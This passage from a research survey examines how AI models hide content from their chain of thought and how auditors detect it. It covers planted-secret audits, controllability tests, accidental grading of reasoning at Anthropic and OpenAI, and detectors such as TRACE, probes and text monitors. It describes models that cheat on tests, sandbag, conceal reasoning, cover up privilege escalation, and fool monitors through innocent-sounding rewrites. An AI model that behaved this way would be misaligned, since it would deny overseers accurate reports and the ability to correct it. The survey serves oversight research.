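Reading the activations was less useful overall. It raised average success on document-trained models from 40.2% to 46.9% after the milder treatment, but lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points after KTO. Sometimes the tool found good evidence that the investigator failed to use. For the model that hard-codes test answers, SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

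One attempt to make the models more honest did the most harm, lowering the investigator's overall success from 35.5% to 22.3%. The researchers computed the difference between the activations behind honest and deceptive replies and added it to the model's activations. The models then often admitted to faults they did not have, so confessions obtained this way need as much checking as denials.

People have run similar audits. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it, and three of four human teams discovered the objective. In a later auditing game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues (2025), access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. These results come from very few attempts because human audits are hard to run again: a team that has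 learned the answer cannot repeat the audit.

### Limits of planted secrets

In all of these experiments except the first word game, researchers trained the models to imitate examples of concealment, so it is unsurprising that the models then concealed things. The results don't show how often ordinary training produces a model with something to hide, or whether such a model would hide it.

Planted secrets may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues (2025), who showed that narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces in a model's activations. In a draft of their later study, Cywiński and colleagues fine-tuned the word-game and gender models without any unrelated conversations. This biased the activations towards the secret and made the internal methods look unrealistically good on the word game, so they added ten times as much ordinary chat as secret material.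 The first word-game study used only game conversations, so its results for the logit lens and SAE may be inflated for the same reason.

The auditors also had help they would not have with a real model. Cywiński and colleagues told their auditors what kind of secret to look for, and every model in AuditBench has a quirk. A real auditor has to be able to conclude that there is nothing to find, and none of these success rates measures how often a method would report a secret or quirk in a model that has none.

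The comparisons between methods are more informative than the success rates. The researchers know each secret is present, so a method that misses it has failed. If that method finds nothing in a released model, the result is weak evidence that the model has no secret.

### Telling a model to keep something out of its reasoning

Most released models have not been trained to hide a particular secret, but they might still be able to hide one when they have a reason to. Researchers study this by asking a model to leave something out of its chain of thought and checking whether it can.

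OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, measured how well models can control their chains of thought, which OpenAI calls controllability. The test suite pairs questions from science, general knowledge and programming benchmarks with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain words relevant to the problem, write only in lower case, or end each sentence with a given word. Across 13 models, the share of reasoning texts that complied ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

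Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores only slightly. An automated search for better prompts helped on the instructions used in the search, but the gains carried over poorly to new ones. These results are good evidence that the models of early 2026 could not easily conceal their reasoning on request.

Scores also fell as the reasoning got longer, as would be expected when a single slip counts as failure. If a forbidden word would naturally come up 50 times and the model avoids it 95% of the time, independently on each occasion, it gets through the whole text without a slip in about 8% of attempts. This all-or-nothing measure suits a monitor that needs only one mention to raise an alarm. Small improvements in avoidance can also raise scores quickly. If the model avoided the word 99% of the time, it would succeed in about 61% of attempts.

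An instruction is also much weaker than a reward. Rewards changed the wording of Skaf and colleagues' small models, which did not have to understand or remember a request. OpenAI's study warns that low controllability does not guarantee readable reasoning, because direct training pressure on the chain of thought could still make it less informative. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) cites a study by Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh (2026) in which a small amount of fine-tuning raised controllability.

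### Leaving out words and changing style

Van Deventer and colleagues tested open-weight models on eight instructions and graded their compliance from 0 to 1. Qwen3-32B averaged 0.08 and OLMo-3.1-32B 0.03, but the much larger GLM-5.2 averaged 0.50. These scores are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because the instructions and scoring differ, but they show that not all models had low controllability by October 2026.

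Many failures came at the first word. Qwen3-32B's probability of opening its reasoning with "Okay" was 99.9%, and it fell only to 99.4% when an instruction called for something else. A model told to write in capitals has already failed if it starts with "Okay". Some of the low scores may therefore reflect a fixed habit at the start of the reasoning more than a general inability to control the text.

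This explanation applies mainly to instructions that change the style of the reasoning or add something to it, while concealment depends more on leaving things out. Van Deventer and colleagues tested omission with two instructions, to avoid a given word and to avoid the first person. Across twelve models, scores on these two tests had a correlation of 0.74. Their correlation with scores on the other six instructions averaged −0.29, so models that were better at writing in capitals or numbering their sentences were, if anything, slightly worse at leaving words out.

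Models that were better at adding things or changing style tended to have reasoning that was easier for a monitor to follow, while those that were better at omission were often harder to monitor. These correlations are rough, since they come from twelve models and two tests of omission. But they suggest that a single average score, such as OpenAI's headline range, could fail to show a rise in omission, the ability that matters most for hiding.

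Omitting a word when instructed is only a proxy for concealment. If "Heron" is the code name for a warehouse move next spring, for example, a model could avoid the word throughout its reasoning and still write openly about the move.

### Newer models

The trend since March 2026 has been towards more control. In OpenAI's March study, one small model's controllability fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning, which suggested that further training might keep the ability low. But OpenAI's November study found that training on model-written text can also raise controllability. The direction seems to depend on the details of the training, so a developer cannot assume that the next model will also score low.

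The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a similar change in December. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from tests of unreleased models that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One of these properties is models' difficulty in leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. Recent models are better at omitting it than earlier ones, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

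The same tests suggest that omission may be getting easier partly because models can solve harder problems without writing out their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this has less need to write down the part it has been told to leave out. AISI's results on omission come only from models explicitly told to leave something out, and they include no estimate of how often models do so in ordinary use.

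## Evidence from production training and frontier models

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers penalised reasoning on purpose, usually in small models. Developers of the largest models have generally tried to keep reasoning out of the reward. Anthropic (2025) restated this practice in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports the model's abilities and safety tests. In spring 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had mistakenly let graders read some chains of thought. These mistakes provide evidence on whether light, unplanned pressure changes what a frontier model writes.

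### How the graders came to read the reasoning

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a technical error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model at the time. In about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task), the reward code had access to the chain of thought. The affected episodes covered computer use through a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, though Anthropic gives no separate percentage for them.

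The reasoning could have influenced the reward in the 8% of episodes, but it may have done so in far fewer. Code that compares a final number with the correct answer gives the same reward whatever the reasoning contains. But in some cases the code included preference models, which are networks trained to predict which response people would like better. A preference model could easily give a lower score to reasoning that describes a shortcut. Anthropic does not specify how many of the episodes used one.

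*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an article by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes earlier lapses. A separate error exposed reasoning to graders in under 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Graders also saw the reasoning of the older Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not been clear about whether it wanted to avoid this.

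Redwood Research suggests that checking what the reward function received in 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of samples were affected, this check would miss the error about once in 4,000 tries. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. A more thorough method is to change the chain of thought in many samples, keep everything else the same, and see whether the reward changes.

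In the same article, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward, and noted how openly those models described plans to misbehave. OpenAI then disclosed in May that it had made a similar mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that OpenAI found the problem when it built a system to detect training that graded reasoning and ran it on past runs. The graders were language models that scored transcripts, and those scores fed into the reward. In the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, a reasoning model, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (complete attempts at a task). The problem also affected other released models, including GPT-5.4 Instant.

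### What OpenAI's checks rule out

OpenAI compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that could not. The two kinds of grader agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. This rules out a large effect, such as the grader lowering its score for one in five trajectories because of something in the reasoning.

OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study that measures how well a monitor can work out facts about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, call the measure g-mean². A g-mean is the geometric mean of two rates, so its square is their product:

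g-mean² = (share of positive cases the monitor catches) × (share of negative cases it clears)

A monitor that catches 90% of the cases it should flag and clears 95% of the others scores 0.855. The score stayed fairly constant over the stages of training in which the graders saw the reasoning. OpenAI also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the score was unaffected. It did not rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the only evidence for that model is a comparison of scores over time. If other parts of the training made the reasoning easier to monitor, they could have hidden some damage caused by the grading.

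OpenAI's third line of evidence came from experiments that deliberately graded reasoning. All but one of them applied this grading pressure to more samples than any released model had received, yet the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change. Redwood Research found this compelling for those properties. Other properties might change faster, particularly those involving statements a model rarely makes.

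### How a rare statement could disappear

Redwood Research gives an example that would be consistent with all the published evidence. Suppose that GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the trajectories that the affected grader scored. Suppose also that the grader gave a lower reward in those cases and no others. The penalty would then apply to

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

of all trajectories, or 15 in every million. (The review prints a figure ten times as high, which is a slip.) Over the course of training, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal, while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same.

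The comparison between graders would probably miss this. Redwood Research thinks two graders that can't see the reasoning could plausibly disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ. In a sample of 10,000 trajectories, that would produce about 300 disagreements, varying by about 17 from sample to sample. The mentions of power would add only about 10 more.

The monitorability score would not show it either, because a monitor could still work out everything else from the reasoning. Even if the score's tests included such statements, losing them would barely lower the score. If the monitor's success rate on positive cases fell from 90% to 89.9%, the score would fall from 0.855 to 0.854.

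Unlike these checks, training adds up small effects over an enormous number of examples. OpenAI has not published the size of the run, but Redwood Research guesses that it might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case 0.0015% would be 150 million tokens. The comparison also could not rule out a larger effect, with access to the reasoning changing the score in 1% of the affected trajectories, or up to 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood Research thinks this is plausibly more reinforcement learning than almost any published study has used to measure how quickly such pressure damages monitorability.

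That comparison assumes that weak pressure over a long run has the same effect as strong pressure over a proportionally shorter one. Under this assumption, if the reasoning accounts for one ten-thousandth of the standard deviation in reward, N trajectories would change the reasoning about as much as N/10,000 trajectories in which only the reasoning affected the reward. Redwood Research knows of no strong evidence against this assumption, but it may not hold. For example, a KL term that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour might cancel very weak pressure but have little effect on strong pressure.

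OpenAI may already know that this scenario did not happen. If the model had mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of trajectories, anyone searching 10,000 of them would expect to find ten examples, though a milder or vaguer statement would be easier to overlook. OpenAI staff told the reviewers that they considered the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

Even if the scenario were true, monitors might still catch most harmful actions. A model that had stopped mentioning its goals would probably still reveal a damaging plan in its reasoning when it tried to carry one out. Developers would mainly lose early evidence of those goals, and they might then use the model's outputs to train a successor that shared them.

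Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Its reviewers judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern they would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. They estimated a roughly 3% chance that the grading had taught the models not to mention power-seeking goals or other worrying things.

These judgements depend on trust in OpenAI. The company showed the reviewers an early draft and added answers to their most important questions, but several claims still rest on unpublished evidence. The reviewers wrote that the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of cherry-picking its evidence. They suggested that OpenAI publish the average effect of access on the grader's score, divided by the standard deviation of the reward, and repeat its deliberate experiments on rarer kinds of statement. The second suggestion seems more useful because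 it would directly test whether a rare statement can disappear under such light pressure.

### Anthropic's checks on Mythos Preview

Anthropic's risk update does not report a comparison of graders or a rerun without the error. Anthropic says it does not know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning, but finds it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. The company did run several tests of concealment for other reasons.

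In one experiment, Anthropic replaced a model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved them just as well. This is good evidence that the model was not using a private code in its maths, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning left anything out, because a paraphrase would normally omit the same things.

SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret side task alongside its main one without alerting a monitor. Mythos Preview did this about 3.8% of the time when it wrote long chains of thought, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models, including Opus 4.6. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6 with the same error, so the error cannot explain the improvement by itself unless it affected Opus 4.6 much less.

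The other results do not show a consistent increase in secrecy. On a similar test that Anthropic considers closer to its own internal use, Mythos Preview did slightly better or worse than earlier models depending on the setting. When an automated investigator tried to extract a password over long conversations, Mythos Preview kept it secret less reliably than Opus 4.6. Anthropic put the secrets in the prompt, which may make them harder to keep than secrets learned in training.

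Graders can influence a model's reasoning without seeing it. Mythos Preview's answers, which graders do see, sometimes contain text that resembles its private reasoning, and what the model learns from the grading of that text may carry over to its chain of thought. Anthropic also begins training with transcripts from earlier Claude models, which learned from transcripts of still earlier ones. The first of these models had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning, and later models may have learned to do the same from the transcripts.

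Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Redwood Research authors, guesses that Claude models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models. He attributes this largely to indirect pressures of this kind and does not think the accidental grading was the main cause. OpenAI also trains some models on the outputs of earlier ones, and a commenter on the review of its disclosure argued that this could make the newer models' reasoning look respectable even if the earlier models had hidden nothing. If so, repeating a run without the grading error would not give a clean baseline, because the model could already have the habit when the run began.

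### Thoughts that appear only in the activations

Anthropic also looked for things that Mythos Preview represented internally but did not write down. *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests, Anthropic's interpretability tools indicated that the model suspected it was being tested but did not mention this in its reasoning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which the model reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from a grader, while its written reasoning mentioned none of this.

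Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model includes two case studies of cover-ups. In one, the model had worked around a restriction on its permissions, and in the other it had gained access to the correct answer. Anthropic's risk update adds that all the severe incidents the company observed, including the rare cases of apparent concealment, involved earlier versions of the model.

A representation associated with tests might become active just because a prompt looks artificial, without affecting the model's behaviour. To check this, Anthropic inhibited the representations linked to awareness of being tested. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, but the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. The model's unwritten awareness of being tested therefore seems to have influenced some of its behaviour, although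 inhibiting a representation can also disturb other processes in the network.

No published evidence links any of these cases to the accidental grading. Anthropic has no copy of Mythos Preview trained without the error for comparison, and such silence could have other causes. Recognising that a prompt looks like a test doesn't require a long series of steps, so a model may never need to write it down. Yan and Hewitt's models also failed to mention most of their cheating even when nobody had penalised them for mentioning it.

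A reader of Redwood Research's article suggested a rough test. The error affected only certain kinds of task, so researchers could compare how the model controls its reasoning on those tasks and on programming. A difference would suggest that the error had an effect, but finding none would be only weak evidence against one, because Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found that hiding learned on some tasks could carry over to others.

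### Training against overreach without rewarding cover-ups

Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes gave themselves extra privileges or took destructive shortcuts to finish a task. Anthropic responded by adding training tasks that penalised such behaviour. By the earlier argument, this penalty could have taught the model to hide its shortcuts.

The company tried to prevent this by rewarding the model only for avoiding the unwanted behaviour, not for completing these tasks. In the earlier arithmetic, a penalty had to outweigh the extra task score that hidden cheating earned over honest work. Without a task reward, there is no extra score to outweigh, so any penalty is enough as long as the grader flags hidden misbehaviour more often than honest work. In some versions, the transcript already contained the misbehaviour, and training taught the model to admit what had gone wrong and avoid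 making it worse.

Anthropic did not see the severe incidents again in later versions, which is encouraging but does not show how much these tasks contributed. Its other training tasks still reward success, so the model could in principle learn to hide shortcuts in those tasks.

### Models that have less need to write

Models may also write less of their reasoning because they can do more of it internally. OpenAI's November study, described earlier, supports this explanation with a link between reasoning without a chain of thought and lower perplexity in the base model. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token:

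perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Text often skips steps. One plausible reason for the link is that a network has to work out those steps internally to predict what comes next.

Developers lower perplexity because doing so generally makes models more capable, but it would also make reasoning harder to monitor, even if no grader ever saw that reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that perplexity correlates strongly with the length of task a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and calls on all the leading companies to publish this relationship for their own models. A correlation across models cannot fully separate the effect of perplexity from that of other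 improvements made at the same time.

Changes to a network's architecture can have the same effect. The post cites a news report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes its activations through some of the same layers more than once, so it can take more steps in sequence before it has to write a token. OpenAI's study also found that some changes in architecture improve reasoning without written steps.

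The evidence on models' ability to control their chains of thought is less consistent, since further training can lower or raise that ability. In OpenAI's March study, larger models had somewhat more control, though the effect tapered off among the largest. The November study concludes that this control and the ability to reason without written steps, though imperfect proxies for monitorability, together suggest that models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. The weakening that Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found in their own tests is consistent with that conclusion.

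Models in early 2026 were still limited in how well they could reason internally. Mythos Preview could solve much longer maths problems with a chain of thought than without one. Without one, it did slightly better if it could write meaningless filler such as "1 2 3", apparently because the extra tokens let the network do more computation. But that computation has to be almost entirely parallel, because no useful intermediate result passes from one token to the next. Anthropic therefore expected the model to be significantly worse at complex tasks when it had to keep its reasoning about them out of the text.

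As this limit weakens, penalties on disclosure also become riskier. In the worked example, hiding the plan lowered the task score for cheating from 0.95 to 0.85. Suppose a more capable model can make the same plan internally and score 0.95 whether or not it writes the plan out. Hidden cheating then beats open cheating under any penalty, and honest work is the best choice only when λ exceeds 10, up from 7.5. Even the light pressure of the accidental grading would then favour leaving the plan out, though it might be too weak to change the model noticeably.

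## How well methods for detecting hidden content work

As models do more of their reasoning internally, developers learn less from reading what they write. Developers can also look for hidden content in a model's behaviour, its activations or its response to retraining. The results below come from audits, in which researchers did not include the detector being tested in the training reward. The models had no chance to learn to evade it, so these figures are closer to a best case than to what a developer would see after training against the same detector.

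### Forcing an early answer

A model that copies a leaked answer has that answer before it writes any reasoning, even if it goes on to write a page of plausible working. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, built a test on this called TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation). It measures how much of its written reasoning a model needs before it can earn the reward:

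1. The model reasons and answers as usual.
2. The auditor cuts the reasoning short at several points.
3. At each cut, the auditor closes the reasoning section and makes the model answer at once. On maths problems, Wang and colleagues sampled five answers per cut.
4. The training reward, with whatever loopholes it has, scores these answers, and the auditor averages the scores.
5. The auditor plots the average reward against the share of reasoning kept and takes the area under the curve.
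6. If the area is larger than the average for the same model before reinforcement learning, the response counts as cheating.

Suppose a maths problem has the answer 48, and the prompt happens to label it "problem 48". The invented figures below show the average reward at each cut for a model that works out the answer and one that copies it from the label.

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
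|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works it out | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Copies the label | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each strip under the curve is 0.2 wide, and its height is the average of the two values beside it. The areas are

0.2 × (0 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.9) = 0.38

0.2 × (0.7 + 0.9 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.92

If the original model averaged 0.45, the test flags only the second response, even though both reach the right answer and their full reasoning could look similar.

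Wang and colleagues trained small and medium-sized models on tasks with planted loopholes. In maths, either the problem number in the prompt gave away the answer or the grader accepted any negative number. To find out which responses relied on a leaked answer, they replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model failed. They compared TRACE with text monitors, using a monitor with 72 billion weights for maths and one with 32 billion for code. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that really cheat with the share of cheating responses that are flagged, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. On a model trained with leaked answers, TRACE scored close to 1.0 in maths, and the text monitor scored about 0.7. In code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the text monitor less than 0.1.

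The text monitor did better when the leaked answer was itself a small calculation, because the model tended to write that calculation out and the 72-billion-weight monitor could catch it. TRACE therefore adds most to text monitoring when the cheat is too simple to need any writing. It cannot be used on a model that writes no reasoning, as happened with one of the smallest models, and it is less sensitive if the original model already cheats.

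Wang and colleagues also tried to discover a loophole from the scores alone. They sorted responses into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group and asked a language model to compare them, and the model identified the leaked problem numbers. But they had told the model that cheating cases typically had hints at the beginning of the question, so this is weak evidence that the method could find a loophole nobody suspected.

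### Early answers from honest models

TRACE needs a reward to score the forced answers. In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead compared them with the model's own final answer, as Zhou and Tao's early-commitment monitors did. They gave a small Qwen model 50 school maths problems, with and without the correct answer as a hint, and recorded the point in the reasoning at which at least four of five forced answers first matched the final one. The median was 3% of the way through the reasoning with the hint and 73% without it. The AUROC was 0.878, which is good enough to rank responses for closer inspection but not to judge any single response.

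Shen and colleagues left the hint in the prompt when they forced the model to answer early, so the model could read the answer from the hint. The test therefore shows that the answer was available early, but not that the model relied on it. On easy problems, the model sometimes committed to an answer early in both conditions.

Larger models often settle on an answer before their written reasoning reveals it, even when the prompt contains no hint. *Reasoning Theater*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, compared forced answers, probes and a text monitor on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On the easier, recall-based questions in MMLU, forced answers and probes often revealed the final choice from the start of the reasoning, well before the text monitor could infer it. On harder graduate-level science questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together.

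An early answer may mean only that the question was easy. To use it as evidence of cheating, an auditor needs to compare it with honest responses to questions of similar difficulty. Even then, the test will miss cheating that takes as much reasoning as the real task.

### Probes after a text monitor fails

A probe might still detect misbehaviour that a model has learned to keep out of its text. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a study from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, tested this by rewarding open models both for completing tasks and for satisfying a text monitor. One set of programming problems had honest solutions, while another task, Largest Island, rewarded only cheating. The models kept cheating but learned to write reasoning that looked harmless. Simple linear probes, which were not part of the reward, still had high recall on the activations behind that reasoning.

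Recall is the share of cheating that a detector catches, so a probe that flagged everything would have perfect recall. The programming problems are the more useful test because they could also be solved honestly, which makes it possible to check whether the probe can distinguish cheating from honest success. The result still shows that obfuscation in the text doesn't necessarily remove the signal in the activations. The study also found that cheating made the activations behind the reasoning diverge from those behind the answer, so a probe's success may depend on which part of the response it reads.

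The probe from *HACKTRACE*, which suppressed cheating when its score was used in the reward, performed very well as an auditing tool. Jiang and colleagues tested it on problems it had not seen in training. They measured how often each detector ranked a cheating attempt above an honest one at the same problem, so no detector could succeed just by recognising problems that invite cheating. They used two settings, one where the model could edit the tests and one where it could not.

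| Detector | All problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B prompted as a monitor | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 |
| Simple features of the final code and tests | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Probe alone | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Probe and code features combined | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

The prompted monitor failed mainly at recognising edited tests. It was almost perfect when the only way to cheat was to write the expected outputs into the solution. The simple code features nearly matched the probe because the cheating was visible in the final files. These results support probes as fast, accurate monitors of coding, but they provide little evidence about whether probes can detect cheating that leaves no trace in the code.

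Jiang and colleagues also found that detectors depend heavily on how their training data is labelled. Some were trained with only the cheats that fooled the visible tests labelled as positive, and failed attempts labelled as negative. When the tests were editable, most of these detectors ranked attempted cheats below honest work. The probe also transferred unreliably to a different set of programming problems. One version scored 0.917, while another scored 0.634 despite having done better in validation.

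Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared detectors on nine tasks about ordinary reasoning, such as predicting whether a model was about to stop thinking. When the test data differed from the training data, probes or simple word-frequency classifiers beat monitors based on GPT-5.2 on six of the nine. No method was best on every task. The success of the word-frequency classifiers suggests that language-model monitors miss some useful evidence in the text.

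### How average accuracy hides failures

*A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, 2026) shows that a text monitor's accuracy across all tested cheating, the single figure researchers usually report, can hide near-total failure on the cases where reading the reasoning matters most. The study used 1,095 recorded cheats by an AI agent on command-line tasks. In about 77%, the agent's commands and their outputs revealed the cheat. In the other 23%, a monitor that saw only the commands missed it, and the reasoning provided the evidence.

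Shiromani and Richter had a second model rewrite a model's reasoning to sound like honest engineering while leaving every command and output unchanged. The monitor's catch rate fell from 96% to 4% on the cases that depended on reasoning, but only from 98% to 73% on a random sample of all cases. A neutral paraphrase had little effect, so the drop came from losing the evidence of intent rather than from rewriting itself.

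The overall catch rate is a weighted average:

C = 0.77 × C_actions + 0.23 × C_reasoning

After the rewrite, the monitor still caught 92% of the cheats that were visible in the actions. The formula gives 0.77 × 92% + 0.23 × 4%, or about 72%, close to the observed 73%. A monitor that caught every visible cheat and none of the others would catch 77% of all cheats. Developers should therefore report the catch rate for cheats that aren't visible in the actions separately, as Shiromani and Richter recommend.

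Instructing the monitor to ignore the agent's account and judge only the commands did not solve the problem. It caught 4% of the disguised cheats. Its average suspicion score fell from 0.84 to 0.14 after the rewrite, although the commands were identical, so the account was still affecting its judgment. Giving the monitor a genuine solution for comparison raised the catch rate to 48%. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), which introduces an unrelated benchmark also named TRACE, likewise found that comparison helps. GPT-5.2 detected 63% of cheats when shown several attempts together and 45% when shown them one at a time.

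Agents did not cause such a collapse on their own. Shiromani and Richter told agents based on Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek to cheat and to describe their work innocently. The monitor caught all 127 resulting cheats, and it still caught 124 of them after the same kind of rewrite, mostly because the commands revealed the cheating. Its threshold was low, however, and it also flagged 8% of honest solutions from two of the agents and 26% from GPT-5.4. The 4% figure is best read as showing how far a monitor's performance could fall if training taught an agent to write this way.

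### The methods side by side

The methods differ in the access they need and what they miss. A behavioural check here means any test of what the model does, such as running its program on hidden tests or asking the lease question in the Heron example.

| Method | Access needed | What it can reveal | Known blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text monitor | The reasoning, and preferably the actions | Stated plans and obvious substitution | Internalised reasoning, and innocent-sounding accounts of bad actions |
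| Behavioural check | Ability to change inputs or run the outputs | Content that still drives behaviour, and false explanations of it | Situations nobody tests |
| Early-answer test | Ability to cut the reasoning and force an answer | Answers the model had before it wrote its reasoning | Cheats as laborious as the task; false alarms on easy questions |
| Probe | Activations and labelled examples | Information in the network that the text leaves out | New kinds of content, and knowledge not in use at that moment |
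| Relearning test | Permission to retrain, and related material | Suppressed knowledge | Facts hidden separately from one another, and skills that do not divide into facts |
| Elicitation | Prompts alone, or control over the model's reply | Suppression and distortion | Secrets that the chosen prompts do not reach |

An outside auditor who can only use the chatbot is largely limited to behavioural checks and simple elicitation, because companies often hide the model's full reasoning. These methods can establish some cases of suppression, but they are a poor basis for concluding that a model has forgotten something.

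### What a positive or negative result establishes

If the assistant in the Heron example names the Leeds warehouse and the date of the move, and nobody supplied either, it has retained the plan, even if earlier tests failed to find it. When a test finds nothing, the knowledge may be gone or the test may have missed it.

Goodfire's results show that a test can easily miss information a model represents. Probes that read activations at a single token predicted the model's answers to MMLU questions with at most 32% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Probes that combined activations from across the text averaged 88%. An auditor who had tried only single-token probes might have concluded that the model barely represented the answer.

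In this hypothetical example, a positive test result is stronger evidence than a negative one. Suppose an auditor thinks it 50% likely that a model retains certain knowledge, and uses a test that detects retained knowledge 60% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. A positive result raises the probability of retention to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.05), or 92%. A negative result lowers it only to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.95), or 30%. Reducing false alarms would make a positive result more conclusive, but a negative result is nearly conclusive only if the test almost never misses retained knowledge.

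A positive result still needs checking, because the test itself may have helped the model answer. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* gives an example using TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. The researchers trained a model released before TOFU existed on multiple-choice questions about some of these authors. It then did significantly better on questions about others, whom it could not have known about. The questions evidently shared patterns that helped the model guess, so a similar gain in an unlearned model would not prove that it remembered any of the authors.

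The same paper calculates how much an optimised prompt could carry. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 holds

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

while 55% of the answers to 1,300 four-option questions amount to about 1,430 bits. The prompt therefore has room for the answers it seems to recover. This is only an upper limit, and a search that saw fewer than ten of the questions, as in the attack they examined, had little opportunity to encode the rest. But it's a good reason to prefer short, ordinary prompts.

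Positive results from probes can also mislead because a classifier trained on labelled examples may combine clues that the model never used. Shiromani and Richter trained probes on the activations of open-weight monitors that had read the disguised cheats. The best probe separated these from honest work with an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.69 for the same monitor's own verdicts. Their follow-up tests could not establish that the monitor had recognised the cheats and failed to report them.

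In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models for a second team to examine in a blind audit. Two of the models sandbagged, or concealed an ability during testing, by underperforming on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The second team spent 160 working hours questioning the models and probing their activations. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other, and wrongly accused all three harmless models.

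The second team then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in the sandbagging models. One demonstration can hardly teach a whole subject, so this is strong evidence that the models already had the ability. However, the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too. Recovery can therefore show that a model had an unused ability without showing that anyone had trained the model to hide it.

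### When absence becomes credible

To credibly claim that a model lacks some knowledge, an auditor has to show that the tests would have found the knowledge if it were there. In the Heron example, the company could prepare two comparison models, one that has never seen the Heron papers and one that has learned their contents and then learned to deny them. A test is informative if it finds the plan in the second model and not in the first. Deeb and Roger checked their relearning test similarly, using birthdays they knew the network still stored.

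The company would then want the audited assistant to match the model that never saw the papers on several different tests:

- It recommends the same length of lease, and continues to do so when the question changes.
- Repeated questions in several languages recover no more of the plan. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that forgetting in one language does not necessarily carry over to others, and *SoK* warns that always taking the most probable token can underestimate what a model retains.
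- Retraining on half the papers brings back no more of the other half.
- Newly trained probes read no more of the plan from its activations.
- Its general ability is intact.

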